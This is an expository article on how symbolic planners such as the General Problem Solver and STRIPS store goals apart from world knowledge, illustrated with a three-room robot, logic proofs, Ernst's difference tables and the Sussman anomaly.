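# Goals as Replaceable Inputs in Symbolic Planners and Belief–Desire–Intention Agents

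## What it means to store a goal apart from knowledge

Symbolic planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions from an explicit description of the world, written in symbols a person can read. Researchers have built such programs since the late 1950s, when the General Problem Solver appeared. Most of these programs store the goal separately from the description of the world, so a user who wants a different result can change the goal without changing the description.

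Belief–desire–intention (BDI) agents, a later family of programs, also store goals apart from knowledge. They keep separate records of beliefs, desires and intentions, where an intention is a course of action the program has committed to. Separating goals from knowledge also contributed to a much broader idea, that the same knowledge can serve any goal. How much the engineering supports that idea depends on details that short histories tend to skip, such as what a user could swap and what somebody then had to rebuild. A toy problem small enough to check by hand makes those details easier to see.

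### The parts of a planning problem

Rooms A, B and C lie in a row. A robot starts in A, and a package lies in C. The robot can move to an adjoining room, pick up the package and put it down. This is a simplified version of the running example in Nau's *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (2025), a set of lecture slides for a planning textbook, with one package instead of two containers.

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, as the program represents it. Here the robot is in one of three rooms, and the package is either in one of three rooms or in the robot's grip, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 states. These states leave out the package's weight and whether the doors are open, because the program doesn't represent them. The number of states also depends on how the program records facts. Nau's version records a carried container twice, once as the container's location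 and once as the robot's cargo. Doing the same here would give 24 combinations, half of them contradictory, such as the package being in the robot's grip while the robot is carrying nothing. A planner never reaches the contradictory ones if the starting state is sensible and the actions are written properly.

An *action*, which many older programs call an operator, turns one state into another. Its description lists what must be true beforehand and what changes:

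- move(x, y) needs the robot in x, with x next to y. Afterwards the robot is in y.
- pick-up(x) needs the robot and the package both in x. Afterwards the robot holds the package.
- put-down(x) needs the robot in x, holding the package. Afterwards the package is in x.

Anything an action's description doesn't mention stays the same, so a held package travels with the robot without an extra line under "move". Filling in the rooms gives ten specific actions: four moves, three pick-ups and three put-downs.

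The *world model* is the program's description of the current state and of what each action does. The current state keeps changing while the rest stays fixed, so we write the two separately, with s0 for the starting state and D for the vocabulary, the layout of the rooms and the actions.

A *goal*, G, is the condition that a user asks the program to bring about, given as data. It usually describes only part of a state. "Package in A" doesn't specify where the robot ends up, so three of the twelve states satisfy it. The *goal test* checks whether a given state is one of those three. If the robot is in A but still holding the package, the test fails because the model records the package as held, not as in A.

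A *plan* is a sequence of actions, and *search* is the business of generating candidate sequences until one works. Put together, the general form is

Plan(D, s0, G) = ⟨a1, a2, …, an⟩

where each action is possible when its turn comes and the last one leaves the world in a state that satisfies G. The notation has hardly moved in decades. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025), a paper on helping planners with language models, defines a planning problem as the triple ⟨s0, g, D⟩.

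Classical planning makes strong assumptions: the world is finite, only the robot changes it, every action has one certain result, and the program can see the whole state. Nau points out that most real environments violate these assumptions. For example, a gripper may slip on a doorknob, or someone else may put an object on the robot. The classical case is still the right place to start when asking what a goal is and where it is stored, because that is where goals are most likely to be separable from knowledge.

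Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the printed version of their Turing Award lecture, described problems in general similarly. They wrote that stating a problem means designating "a test for a class of symbol structures" and "a generator of symbol structures", and that solving it means generating a structure that passes the test. In planning, the structures are plans, D and s0 supply the generator, and G supplies the test. The match is close but inexact, because testing a finished plan also requires D to work out where the plan leads.

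Their example was chess. Everyone can recognise checkmate, so the test for a win is easy to write down, but in 1976 no known generator, human or machine, could simply produce a winning strategy.

### Changing only the goal

With the goal "package in A", the shortest plan has six steps: move to B, move to C, pick up the package, move to B, move to A, and put the package down. If we change only the goal G, to "package in B", the shortest plan has five steps: the same first four, then put the package down.

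The simplest way to find these plans is to search forward from s0, listing every state that is one action away, then two, and so on, and dropping repeats. The search reaches "package in B" at step five and "package in A" at step six. By step eight it has covered all twelve states, ending with the package in A and the robot back in C. It visits the states in the same order whichever goal the user has typed, and the goal only determines when it stops.

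It doesn't scale. Ten rooms and ten packages, with a robot that carries one package at a time, already make 200 billion states. A search tree with b branches at every step has b^d branches at depth d. Newell and Simon warned against relying on faster computers to make up for an unselective generator. They recommended having the generator produce only promising candidates.

They used the equation 7X + 2 = 4X + 11 as an example. A blind generator would try numbers for X one after another. A better one compares the equation with the form of an answer, "X = some number", and removes the differences by subtracting 4X from both sides, subtracting 2, and dividing by 3. It uses both the rule that any operation on one side must also be done to the other, which holds for every equation of this type, and the remaining difference between the current expression and the desired one.

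Suppose the user wants the equation in the form "something = 0" instead. The rule about treating both sides alike still applies. The program can handle the new goal unchanged if it works out the differences afresh from whatever form the user supplies, but if the programmer wrote the three steps in as a fixed routine, somebody has to rewrite that routine. Newell and Simon observed that a selective generator has, in effect, built in some of the tests that a solution must pass. These tests make the generator fast, but they can also tie machinery meant for all goals to a particular one.

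### Painting the package red

Some goals fail earlier than this. "Package painted red" means nothing in the three-room world, because the vocabulary has no word for paint.

The difficulty has two stages in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a common notation for planning problems that a competition committee published in 1998. *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a user guide, says that every predicate (a property or relation such as "red" or "in") in a goal should be declared in the domain, the part of a PDDL definition that holds the vocabulary and the actions. So somebody must first add "red" to D. That makes the goal legal to write but does not make it reachable. Until the domain includes an action that changes colours, "red" is what the guide calls a static predicate, true of exactly the things the starting state lists as red. A planner given this goal would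 report success at once if the package was already red, and otherwise fail.

Once a painting action is added, the robot can easily reach the goal by moving to B, then to C, and spraying. *PDDL*, the manual by Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), contains a suitable action, which colours every object in the same place as the robot. The manual includes it only to illustrate a point of syntax. The action adds the new colour without removing the old one, so in the model a package sprayed blue and then red is both. A user who only ever asks for "package red" will never notice, but a user who asks for "red and not blue" will get no plan if the package starts out blue. How good D has to be therefore depends on which goals people give the planner.

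The language for writing goals also limits which goals a planner can be given. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) describes the simplest version of PDDL, in which a goal is a list of facts that must all hold. In the three-room example, this allows 20 goals: the robot in A, B, C or anywhere, combined with the package in A, B, C, the robot's grip or anywhere. But the example's twelve states form 4,096 different sets, and somebody could in principle want any of them, including some that such a list can't express, such as "package in A or B". The manual does provide for "or", but planners need not support it.

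A planner's goal is replaceable only within a given vocabulary and set of actions. *Language-Based Causal Representation Learning* (2022) describes a domain as covering infinitely many problems, which may differ in their objects, starting states and goals but share the same predicates and action descriptions. Goals that those predicates can't express fall outside the domain.

### Two separations that histories run together

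Accounts of early AI often praise the General Problem Solver for keeping "knowledge" apart from "problem solving". Newell and Simon described it as perhaps the first of a series of programs designed to separate general problem-solving mechanisms from the requirements of particular tasks. This *method–task separation* keeps the general solving procedure apart from the description of the problem, including the goal. *Knowledge–goal separation* divides that description into an account of the world and a goal, so that either can change without the other.

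A program can use a fully general method without storing its goal separately. For example, a program might follow whatever rules it reads from a file. For the three rooms, the file tells it to walk to C when empty-handed, pick up the package, walk to A when holding it, and put it down there. A different file would make it run a different task, but no line in this file states the goal. The goal "package in A" is spread across the instructions, so changing the destination to B means editing them.

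A lift is the opposite case. Its controller can only move one cabin in one shaft, and the building's layout may be wired into it, but every passenger changes its goal by pressing a button. Nau's slides mention a similar industrial example, a representation designed for drilling holes in metal, with its own geometric models and procedures. A planner built on it would be useless outside the machine shop, but it could still accept drilling a new hole as its goal.

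The layout of files is a poor guide to either separation. PDDL divides a planning task into a domain, with the vocabulary and the actions, and a problem, with the objects, the starting state and the goal. The problem therefore contains knowledge as well as the goal, since the starting state is knowledge, and a modeller can move much more knowledge into it. *The Universal PDDL Domain* (Haslum and Corrêa, 2024) presents a domain with a single action, "apply", and moves the real actions into the problem, as a list of facts about what each one requires, adds and deletes. Any classical planning problem can be expressed this way, but the modeller has to write out every specific action, which can make the description exponentially larger. For the robot and its package, that means only ten actions. The domain then contains nothing about rooms or packages, but knowledge and goal remain separate, because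 the goal still has its own field and a user can change that field alone.

### Three questions to ask of any system

The claim that a program "can pursue any goal with the same knowledge" may mean several things, and in practice it can be true in one sense but not in another. Three questions help distinguish these senses.

1. Can a user replace the goal without editing the knowledge?
2. Can the program pursue the new goal without new goal-specific guidance?
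3. Does it do about as well with the new goal as with the old?

The red package example shows how a system can fail on replacement and nothing else. Judging replacement requires counting edits anywhere in the system. If a user changes the goal field and then has to add a predicate, repair an action's effects or delete an old rule, the user has changed more than the goal.

*Goal-specific guidance* is anything besides the goal itself that someone must supply, or the program must compute, before the program can pursue that goal efficiently. Suppose the robot has a table showing how many steps remain from each of the twelve states to "package in A". It needs no search, since it can always step to a state with a lower number. When the robot is in B holding the package, the table gives two steps. For the goal "package in B", the correct number is one, but a robot still using the old table would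 carry the package on to A instead of putting it down. The table is therefore useless for the new goal, although D is still accurate.

People can also supply guidance by hand. Ghallab and colleagues, the committee behind PDDL, meant the notation to express only the "physics" of a domain. They wrote that most planners also need "advice", meaning notes on which actions to use for which goals. They deliberately left advice out of the notation, though they expected that almost every planner would have to add some. In their example, a briefcase carries objects between places, and a note can mark "the object is now at the destination" as the main effect of moving the briefcase and "the object is no longer at the starting place" as a side effect. A planner with this note will move the briefcase to get objects somewhere, but never merely to get them away from somewhere.

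That advice is sensible for deliveries. Suppose a similar note on the robot's pick-up action marks "no longer in the room" as a side effect, and the goal is now "package not in C". Two moves and a pick-up would achieve it. A planner that followed the note would not pick up the package for that purpose, though D lists everything it needs. The note fails here because it suits only goals like delivery, and the goal has been replaced.

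A planner's performance on different goals should be judged by how close it comes to the best plan for each goal, how long it takes and how often it finds a plan at all. By this standard, the planner does as well with six steps for A as with five for B, because each is the best plan the rooms allow. Some goals are harder than others, and a program that does worse on them may still be using its knowledge as well as any program could. A more telling comparison is with a program built for the new goal from the start. If that program finds in a second a plan that takes the general planner a week, then the shared knowledge was enough to define the problem but not to solve it in useful time.

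## The General Problem Solver and its table of differences

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, and it already took its goal as an input. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gave an early account of the program, and work on it continued through the 1960s. GPS uses the goal to choose its next step, unlike the blind search through the three rooms, which visited states in the same order whatever the goal was. GPS compares the current state with the goal and looks for an action that would reduce the differences between them.

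In GPS, a state is called an *object*, an action is called an *operator*, and a *difference* is any way in which two objects don't match. Its best-known runs are in symbolic logic, where the objects are expressions and the operators are rules for rewriting them. For example, the expression R·(~P⊃Q) means "R, and if not P then Q". The dot stands for "and", the tilde for "not", the horseshoe for "if … then", and ∨ for "or".

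### Three types of goal

In GPS the word "goal" covers the user's request and also every subgoal that the program creates on the way. There are three types:

- *Transform object A into object B.* GPS compares the two and stops if they match. Otherwise it picks the most important difference, creates a subgoal to reduce it, and then tries to transform the resulting object into B.
- *Reduce difference D between A and B.* GPS looks up an operator relevant to D and creates a subgoal to apply it to A.
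- *Apply operator Q to object A.* If A meets the operator's conditions, GPS applies it and gets a new object. If A doesn't, GPS creates a subgoal to reduce the difference between A and what Q requires, and then tries Q again.

The types call one another, and this recursion is *means-ends analysis*. In the three-room world, the target "package in A" differs from the starting state in the package's location. Putting the package down in A would remove this difference, but the robot must be holding it first. Picking it up requires the robot to be in C, so the robot moves to B and then to C. Once it has the package, GPS returns to the put-down action, finds that the robot is no longer in A, and moves it back. The program works backward from the target to choose actions, but the robot carries them out in forward order.

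Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, a technical manual for one version, assigned a method to each type of goal: matching for Transform goals, finding relevant operators for Reduce goals, and trying operators for Apply goals. None of these methods is specific to logic or any other subject.

### The table and the ranking

To find a relevant operator, GPS consults a *table of connections*, which lists the operators worth trying for each difference. The logic version had twelve rules, of which these matter most here:

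- Rule 1 swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or".
- Rule 5 exchanges A∨B and ~(~A·~B).
- Rule 6 exchanges A⊃B and ~A∨B.
- Rule 7 exchanges (A∨B)·(A∨C) and A∨(B·C), among other forms.
- Rule 8 takes A·B and keeps only A, or only B.

The part of the table that the runs below depend on looks roughly like this:

| Difference | Rules to try |
|---|---|
| A letter that should not be there | 8, 7 |
| The wrong connective | 5, 6 |
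| A "not" too many or too few | 6 |
| Parts in the wrong position | 1 |

GPS also has a ranking of differences by difficulty. It rejects a subgoal if the subgoal's difference is no easier to remove than the one it is already working on. Without a check like this, the program could keep creating subgoals forever, each as hard as the last.

A short run illustrates both. Newell's manual uses it as a worked example, and *General Problem Solver*, a reference page on the program, reproduces a trace ending in the same target. GPS has to turn R·(~P⊃Q) into (Q∨P)·R. It first applies rule 1 to move R to the right, giving (~P⊃Q)·R. The left part now has a horseshoe where the target has an "or". The table lists rule 5, but that rule needs a negated "and" as input, so GPS would first have to change the connective, which is the difference it is already trying to remove. GPS rejects this subgoal as "no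 easier" and tries rule 6, which gives (P∨Q)·R. Applying rule 1 to the left part then produces the target.

### A harder target, and a different one

Newell and Simon's *GPS, A Program that Simulates Human Thought* (1961) compares a less successful run of the program with the work of a student who solved the same problem while thinking aloud. The task was to turn (R⊃~P)·(~R⊃Q) into ~(~Q·P).

The target contains no R, so GPS tries to delete R. It first uses rule 8 to extract the left half, R⊃~P, which lacks the target's Q, and it rejects the subgoal of putting Q back. It then uses rule 8 to extract the right half, ~R⊃Q, which lacks the target's P, and it rejects the subgoal of putting P back.

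The next entry in the table is rule 7, which can merge two occurrences of R into one but needs an "or" in each half. GPS applies rule 6 to the left half and then to the right, and gets (~R∨~P)·(R∨Q). This almost fits, but one R has a "not" and the other doesn't. To change the sign, GPS applies rule 6 to the right half again, which restores the horseshoe it has just removed. Changing the connective once more would return GPS to where it had been, so it rejects that subgoal and has nothing left to try on this path. The published trace covers only the first part of the problem and stops there, after nineteen goals. The student had noticed the same obstacle, that rule 7 would nearly fit if one R had a "not".

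There is a proof in seven steps:

1. R⊃~P, by rule 8.
2. ~R⊃Q, by rule 8.
3. P⊃~R, from line 1 by rule 2, which reverses an implication and negates both sides.
4. P⊃Q, from lines 3 and 2 by rule 12, which chains two implications.
5. ~P∨Q, by rule 6.
6. ~(P·~Q), by rule 5.
7. ~(~Q·P), by rule 1.

The first two lines are the expressions that GPS produced and abandoned. Each lacks a letter that appears in the target, and the missing letter returns only when rule 12 combines the two expressions. The table and the ranking, which worked well on the shorter problem, led GPS away from this proof.

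If only the target changes, to ~R⊃Q, the starting expression, the twelve rules, the list of differences, their ranking and the table all stay the same. The new target has no P, so GPS has to delete that letter, and it again finds rule 8 in the table. The right half of the expression, which was a dead end for the previous target, is now the answer.

A user of GPS could therefore replace the goal without editing the knowledge or supplying new guidance. GPS itself found the new differences and built a new tree of subgoals. Its performance depended on the goal, because a fixed ranking suits some goals better than others. As with the red package, the task's vocabulary and rules also had to allow for the goal.

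### Changing the task

In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank, unless there are no missionaries there. The rules and differences used for logic problems, such as a surplus letter in an expression, don't help here. The relevant differences are how many people are still on the wrong side and where the boat is.

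Newell's manual shows how much of the program someone had to replace to give GPS a new kind of problem. It divides GPS-2-2 into a core, which refers to objects and operators only in the abstract, and a "task environment" for each kind of problem. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic environment another 2,100 and the missionaries environment 900. Newell's instructions for adding a new task cover eighteen entries, including the operators, the table of connections, the ranking of differences and the routine for comparing objects. Some of these were lists, but others were pieces of program. The river crossings didn't fit the format used for logical rules, so the missionaries environment had its own routine to carry them out.

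To have GPS prove something else in logic, a user named another problem on the run's specification sheet and left the environment alone. Switching from logic to the missionaries and cannibals puzzle meant loading a different environment, and a routine first blanked out the old one so that GPS would not use leftover rules or data by mistake.

The separation that histories praise in GPS is therefore the one between method and task. It is usually described as a separation between strategy and knowledge, which is a little too neat, because Newell listed "heuristics" alongside facts and operations as parts of a particular task. The core had the general strategy of finding a difference and reducing it, but the task environment determined which differences counted, which came first and what to do about each. Much of what most people would call strategy therefore belonged to the task.

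Newell, Shaw and Simon's earlier program, the Logic Theory Machine, already separated knowledge from goals. It proved theorems from a stock of axioms, and its users could give it a new theorem to prove without changing the axioms. GPS added a method that could also be used with different axioms, or with river-crossing puzzles instead of logic.

### Who supplied the differences?

In the 1961 paper, Newell and Simon wrote that the task provides the objects and operators, while GPS supplies the differences. This can easily be read to mean that the program worked out for itself which differences mattered, so that a new task would need only a description of the world and a goal.

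The 1963 manual rules that out for GPS-2-2. The people who programmed the logic environment had put in the differences, their ranking and the table that linked them to the rules. GPS did detect differences during a run by comparing expressions, but only differences of the kinds it had been given. The 1961 sentence is true in the sense that the puzzle itself doesn't mention differences. They are part of GPS's method for solving problems, and a person had to work them out for each task.

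Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, was explicit about this. He listed five things that GPS requires before it can start:

1. a description of the solution, or a test for it;
2. terms for describing states;
3. operators, with the conditions for using them;
4. a set of differences, with tests for detecting them;
5. a table of connections between differences and operators.

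The first item is the goal. The second and third describe the world, and the fourth and fifth are guidance. Changing the goal within a well-prepared task affects only the first item, but a new task may require changes to all five.

Simon conceded that there was merit in the complaint that people put much of the effort into structuring a problem and only a fraction into solving it. He also repeated his and Newell's answer to the stronger charge that all of the real work happens during preparation. If that were true, a person given several problems from the same environment would find only the first one difficult, because the preparation for the others would already be done. The logic runs support this answer, since GPS had the same rules and table for both targets and still had plenty of trouble with ~(~Q·P).

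Some problems also lack a definite test for a solution. Simon's example was an architect designing a house, who starts without such a test and may think of new materials or a new kind of structure along the way. GPS can accept a new goal only after somebody has turned it into a description or a test. Simon later described human reason, too, as an instrument for reaching goals that come from outside it.

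### Eleven tasks

Until the mid-1960s, the evidence that GPS was general came from very few tasks. GPS-2-2 had two complete environments, logic and missionaries. George Ernst, a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, set out to extend the range. Ernst and Newell (1969), in *GPS*, a book based on his thesis, reported eleven tasks:

| Task | Target | What GPS needed to know |
|---|---|---|
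| Missionaries and cannibals | Everyone across the river | Boat crossings and the safety rule |
| Father and sons | A father and two sons across | Crossings with a weight limit |
| Tower of Hanoi | All the discs on another peg | Moving a disc, never onto a smaller one |
| Monkey and bananas | The monkey has the bananas | Walking, pushing a box, climbing, grasping |
| Three coins | All the same way up after exactly three moves | Turning over two coins, and a count of moves |
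| Water jugs | Two gallons in the five-gallon jug | Filling, emptying and pouring |
| Bridges of Königsberg | A walk crossing all seven bridges once each | The map, and which bridges are used up |
| Integration | An expression with no integral left in it | Standard integrals and rules of algebra |
| Predicate calculus | A proof of a theorem | Rules of inference |
| Parsing | The grammatical structure of a sentence | A grammar |
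| Letter series | The next letters in a series | Relations such as "same" and "next" |

GPS solved ten of the eleven problems. The exception was the bridges of Königsberg, which Leonhard Euler had proved in the eighteenth century to have no solution. GPS could run out of things to try, but it could not prove that no solution existed.

Each task also needed its own differences, a ranking of them and connections to the operators, though the work of supplying these had changed. Ernst and Newell (1967), in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, dealt with the difficulty that had made the missionaries environment awkward. A format for describing problems has to be broad enough to cover many tasks, yet regular enough for GPS to determine what an operator requires and what it changes. If a river crossing is a piece of program, GPS can run it but can't inspect it. In the later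 version the crossings became data, so the person preparing a task could describe it instead of programming it.

The study also broadened the goals a user could state. In the logic runs the target was one expression, but the coin puzzle accepts either all heads or all tails, so the user needs to state a condition that more than one state can satisfy. The puzzle also requires exactly three moves, so the state must include a count of moves. The coins start with one head and two tails, and turning over both tails makes them all alike in one move. A program that records only the coins can't distinguish that result from a three-move solution. A goal for the same coins with no limit on moves would not need the count.

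The eleven successes and failures are good evidence for the method–task separation, since the same core handled boats, integrals and grammar. They are much weaker evidence about knowledge and goals, because Ernst and Newell mostly gave GPS one or two problems of each kind before moving on to another task with a new specification. To learn how well one specification serves many goals, they would have had to keep the same jugs, for instance, and ask for each amount of water in turn. The tasks were also small, and programs built for a single subject could do much more than GPS in that subject.

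### When the differences are in the right order

Ernst (1969), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Success of GPS*, gave conditions on the set of differences under which GPS is certain to find a solution. In outline, the differences must be ranked from hardest to easiest, and each must have an operator that can remove it. The operators used for an easier difference must leave all the harder ones unchanged, and meeting an operator's conditions must involve only differences easier than the one it removes. GPS can then remove the hardest difference first and never has to return to it.

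In one example, a robot is in room A and a package is in room B. The user wants the robot in B and the package in A. The robot can walk to the other room alone or, if it is in the same room as the package, push the package to the other room and go with it.

| Difference | Push | Walk |
|---|---|---|
| Package in the wrong room (harder) | changes it | no effect |
| Robot in the wrong room (easier) | changes it | changes it |

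The "no effect" in the top right corner makes this table *triangular*, meaning that when the differences are listed in order of difficulty, every cell on one side of the diagonal is blank. GPS works on the package's position first. Pushing requires the robot to be with the package, which depends only on the robot's position, so the robot walks to B, pushes the package to A and walks back to B. If the ranking were reversed, GPS would first send the robot to B and treat that difference as resolved. It would then push the package to A, which would also move the robot to A and bring back the difference in the robot's position.

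This table doesn't specify where the robot or the package should end up, so GPS can use it unchanged for all four ways of placing them. This is about the strongest form of reusable guidance in the GPS literature, but it covers only goals that the two differences can express. If a user asks for "robot and package in the same room" without saying which room, somebody has to add a row for the two being in different rooms, with walking, but not pushing, as a way to change that.

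Many problems have no such table. Each quarter-turn of a face on a Rubik's cube moves eight pieces. If the differences are misplaced pieces and the operators are single turns, no turn fixes the last piece without moving others, whatever order the pieces are fixed in. However, Ernst's conditions are sufficient, not necessary. GPS solved missionaries and cannibals even though every crossing moves the boat and at least one person, so that neither the boat nor the people can be settled without disturbing the other.

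The conditions specify what to look for in a set of differences, but someone still has to find the set. Researchers tried to have the program find it instead. Newell and Simon (1959) explored how GPS might learn such things for itself in *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver*. Banerji and Ernst (1977) were still working on the theory in *A Theory for the Complete Mechanization of a GPS-Type Problem Solver*, and Ernst and Goldstein (1982) returned to the problem in *Mechanical Discovery of Classes of Problem-Solving Strategies*. STRIPS, a planner from the early 1970s, did not need a hand-written table because it computed which actions were relevant from their descriptions.

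## STRIPS and the planning languages that followed

STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) planned for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes from room to room. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) kept the GPS strategy of finding a difference and looking for an action to reduce it. They changed how the program represents a state, which let them drop GPS's hand-written table.

### States, actions and a goal to prove

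In STRIPS a state is a set of formulas in first-order logic, a notation for statements about objects and their relations that includes "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". Fikes and Nilsson call this set the "world model", so in their papers the phrase means the state alone, without the actions. For the three-room robot, the starting state would be:

- IN(ROBOT, A)
- IN(PACKAGE, C)
- NEXT(A, B), NEXT(B, A), NEXT(B, C), NEXT(C, B)

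The goal is also a formula, such as IN(PACKAGE, A). To test whether it holds, STRIPS runs a theorem prover, a program that tries to derive one formula from others. The notation allows goals that the simplest version of PDDL can't express. One is "package in A or B", which is two formulas joined by "or". Another, from an example in the 1971 paper, is to have three boxes together in any one place.

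Each action has a precondition, a *delete list* of formulas that stop being true and an *add list* of formulas that become true:

| Action | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| move(x, y) | IN(ROBOT, x) and NEXT(x, y) | IN(ROBOT, x) | IN(ROBOT, y) |
| pick-up(x) | IN(ROBOT, x) and IN(PACKAGE, x) | IN(PACKAGE, x) | HELD(PACKAGE) |
| put-down(x) | IN(ROBOT, x) and HELD(PACKAGE) | HELD(PACKAGE) | IN(PACKAGE, x) |

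To compute an action's result, STRIPS removes the formulas on the delete list, inserts those on the add list and keeps the rest. An earlier planner by Cordell Green, who worked at the same institute, had no such rule. It described actions entirely in logic, so somebody had to state separately that the package stays in C when the robot moves from A to B, and the prover might have to establish this again after every move. Specifying what an action leaves unchanged is known as the *frame problem*. In *STRIPS*, a technical note written before the program was finished, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) proposed naming only what changes and assuming that the rest stays true.

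Removing a formula from a state, however, leaves its truth undetermined rather than making it false. Suppose the goal is "package not in C". After the robot picks the package up, IN(PACKAGE, C) is gone, but the prover can't derive that the package isn't in C. Somebody has to add a general rule that whatever the robot holds is in no room. This goal therefore requires an edit to the knowledge, although the actions need no change.

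### Finding the relevant action

When the prover can't derive the goal, it leaves behind an unfinished proof. STRIPS treats this as the difference between the state and the goal, and looks for an action whose add list would let the proof continue. With the goal "package in A", it can proceed as follows:

1. The prover fails to derive IN(PACKAGE, A).
2. STRIPS compares the missing formula with the add lists. Both "move" and "put-down" add something of the form IN(…), so both are candidates. But "move" only ever adds the robot's position, which doesn't help a proof about the package, so STRIPS drops it. "Put-down" fits if x is A.
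3. Put-down(A) requires the robot to be in A, which it is, and to be holding the package, which it isn't. Only "pick-up" adds HELD(PACKAGE).
4. Pick-up(x) requires the robot and the package to be in the same room. The package is in C, so the missing formula is IN(ROBOT, C).
5. Move(B, C) would add that, but it requires the robot to be in B. Move(A, B) would put it there, and its precondition already holds.
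6. STRIPS applies move(A, B), move(B, C) and pick-up(C). It returns to put-down(A) and finds that the robot is no longer in A, so it matches the missing formula to move(B, A), and then finds that it needs move(C, B) first.

The result is the earlier six-step plan. For "package in B", the user changes one letter in the goal formula, and step 2 produces put-down(B). The robot is now neither in B nor holding the package, so STRIPS can choose between two missing formulas. Either choice can lead to the same five-step plan, since B is on the way to C.

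GPS would have needed an entry in its table to connect "package in the wrong room" with "put-down". STRIPS finds the connection by matching the difference to the action's add list, which it needs anyway to predict the action's effects. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) counted this matching among the program's key technical ideas.

STRIPS still relied on some hand-made guidance. It chose which subproblem to work on next with a score that took account of the number of goals left, the types of predicate in them and the complexity of the unfinished proof. By the following year, its designers had also starred the more important, or "primary", additions of each action, and STRIPS looked only at these when it searched for a relevant action (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*). For example, pushing a box through a door moves both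 the box and the robot into the next room, but only the box's new position has a star.

This is the same kind of advice as the briefcase note that the PDDL committee later kept out of its notation. In Shakey's rooms the advice did no harm, because every unstarred effect was the starred effect of some other action, and the robot could always walk through the door alone. If the robot could have changed rooms only by pushing a box, STRIPS could not have found a plan to send it to another room.

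### One description, three goals

Fikes and Nilsson tested STRIPS on a model of four rooms and a corridor, with three boxes and a light switch too high for the robot to reach. They used one starting state and one set of seven actions for three different goals:

| Goal | Steps in plan | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Light switch on | 6 | 113.1 |
| Three boxes together | 4 | 66.0 |
| Robot at a point in another room | 5 | 123.0 |

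This tests the separation of knowledge from goals more directly than Ernst and Newell's eleven tasks for GPS, most of which had their own specifications. STRIPS found all three plans with little unnecessary search. Its solution for the boxes used all nine of the subproblems it generated, and even for the switch it used thirteen of twenty-one.

It is still a small test, and the people who wrote the actions knew which goals were coming. One of the seven actions, "turn on light", was useful for only one of the three goals. (The real Shakey could not climb on boxes or work switches.) There was no action for turning a light off, so if a user had asked for the switch to be off again afterwards, STRIPS could have represented the goal but would have found no plan.

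The plan for the light switch also has two wasted steps. The robot goes to a box, climbs onto it, climbs off, pushes it to the switch, climbs on again and turns on the light. Turning on the light requires the robot to be on a box and the box to be next to the switch. The plan meets the first condition too early, so the robot has to climb off to push the box to the switch.

### Two easy goals that interfere

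The best-known example of this trouble uses three blocks, also named A, B and C. C is on A, and B is by itself on the table. The user wants A on B and B on C. The robot can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. Gerald Sussman discussed the problem in his 1973 doctoral dissertation, and it became known as the *Sussman anomaly*.

Each half of the goal is easy alone. "B on C" takes one move. "A on B" takes two, because C has to come off A first. Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024), a popular account, shows what happens when a program tries to do one half and then the other. If it starts with A on B, then B is underneath A and can't move to C. If it starts with B on C, then A is at the bottom of a stack of three. Whichever half comes first, the program has to undo it to achieve the second:

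| Order of work | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "A on B" first | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| "B on C" first | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Both together | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

The three-move plan starts on "A on B" by clearing A, switches to "B on C" and moves B onto C, then returns to the first goal and puts A on B. STRIPS cannot switch goals partway through because it applies an action as soon as its precondition holds. Once A is clear, STRIPS puts it on B, covering B before it has been moved onto C.

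The action's description specifies that putting A on B deletes the fact that B is clear, which moving B requires. But STRIPS ignores delete lists when it looks for relevant actions, as Fikes and Nilsson acknowledged in a footnote to their retrospective. The action descriptions contained enough information to plan for the combined goal, but STRIPS didn't use all of it.

Later planners put off deciding the order of moves. *BLOCKS WORLD*, a set of university lecture notes, lists NOAH, NONLIN and TWEAK among the programs that worked on several subproblems at once. A planner of this kind might choose the three moves first and then check which ones interfere with each other. Moving A onto B covers B, so B must move before that. Moving B onto C would trap C on top of A, so C must move before B. The only order left is the shortest plan, and finding it requires no additions to the description of the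 blocks.

The anomaly also makes it harder to tell whether a planner does about as well with a new goal as with the old one. STRIPS can solve each of the goals "A on B" and "B on C" from the same starting position in the fewest possible moves, but a tester who saw this would learn little about how well it handles "A on B and B on C".

### Plans kept for later

Some of Fikes and Nilsson's contemporaries doubted that chaining actions together automatically was worth the trouble when a programmer could write the longer procedures by hand. Fikes and Nilsson replied that any stock of procedures is finite, and that a robot needs some way to handle tasks slightly beyond those it covers. They conceded that the tasks could not be far beyond, because the search would then become too large. To enlarge the stock, they had STRIPS turn its finished plans into new actions.

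Fikes, Hart and Nilsson called these stored plans MACROPs, for "macro operators". In their example, the robot goes through door D1 from room R1 to room R2, then pushes Box 1 back through D1 into R1. Such a plan is hardly worth keeping unless it also works for other boxes and doors, so the program has to replace the names with variables.

Replacing each name with one variable throughout the plan is too restrictive. R1 appears both as the robot's starting point and as the box's destination, and a single variable would require these to always be the same room. But some names may have to stay. If the second step could only push things from R2 into R1, a version of the plan with any other room in place of R2 would fail.

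Fikes and colleagues therefore had the program replace each occurrence of a name with a separate variable and then redo the proofs of the preconditions. The program merged two variables, or restored a name, only where a proof required it. In the example, the robot must enter the room where the box is, but the box need not end up in the room where the robot started. The robot can therefore use a plan made for bringing a box back to its starting room to push a box into a third room instead.

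STRIPS stored each plan in a triangular table, which recorded the facts that each step added and the later steps that needed them. It could use this table to extract only the useful part of an old plan.

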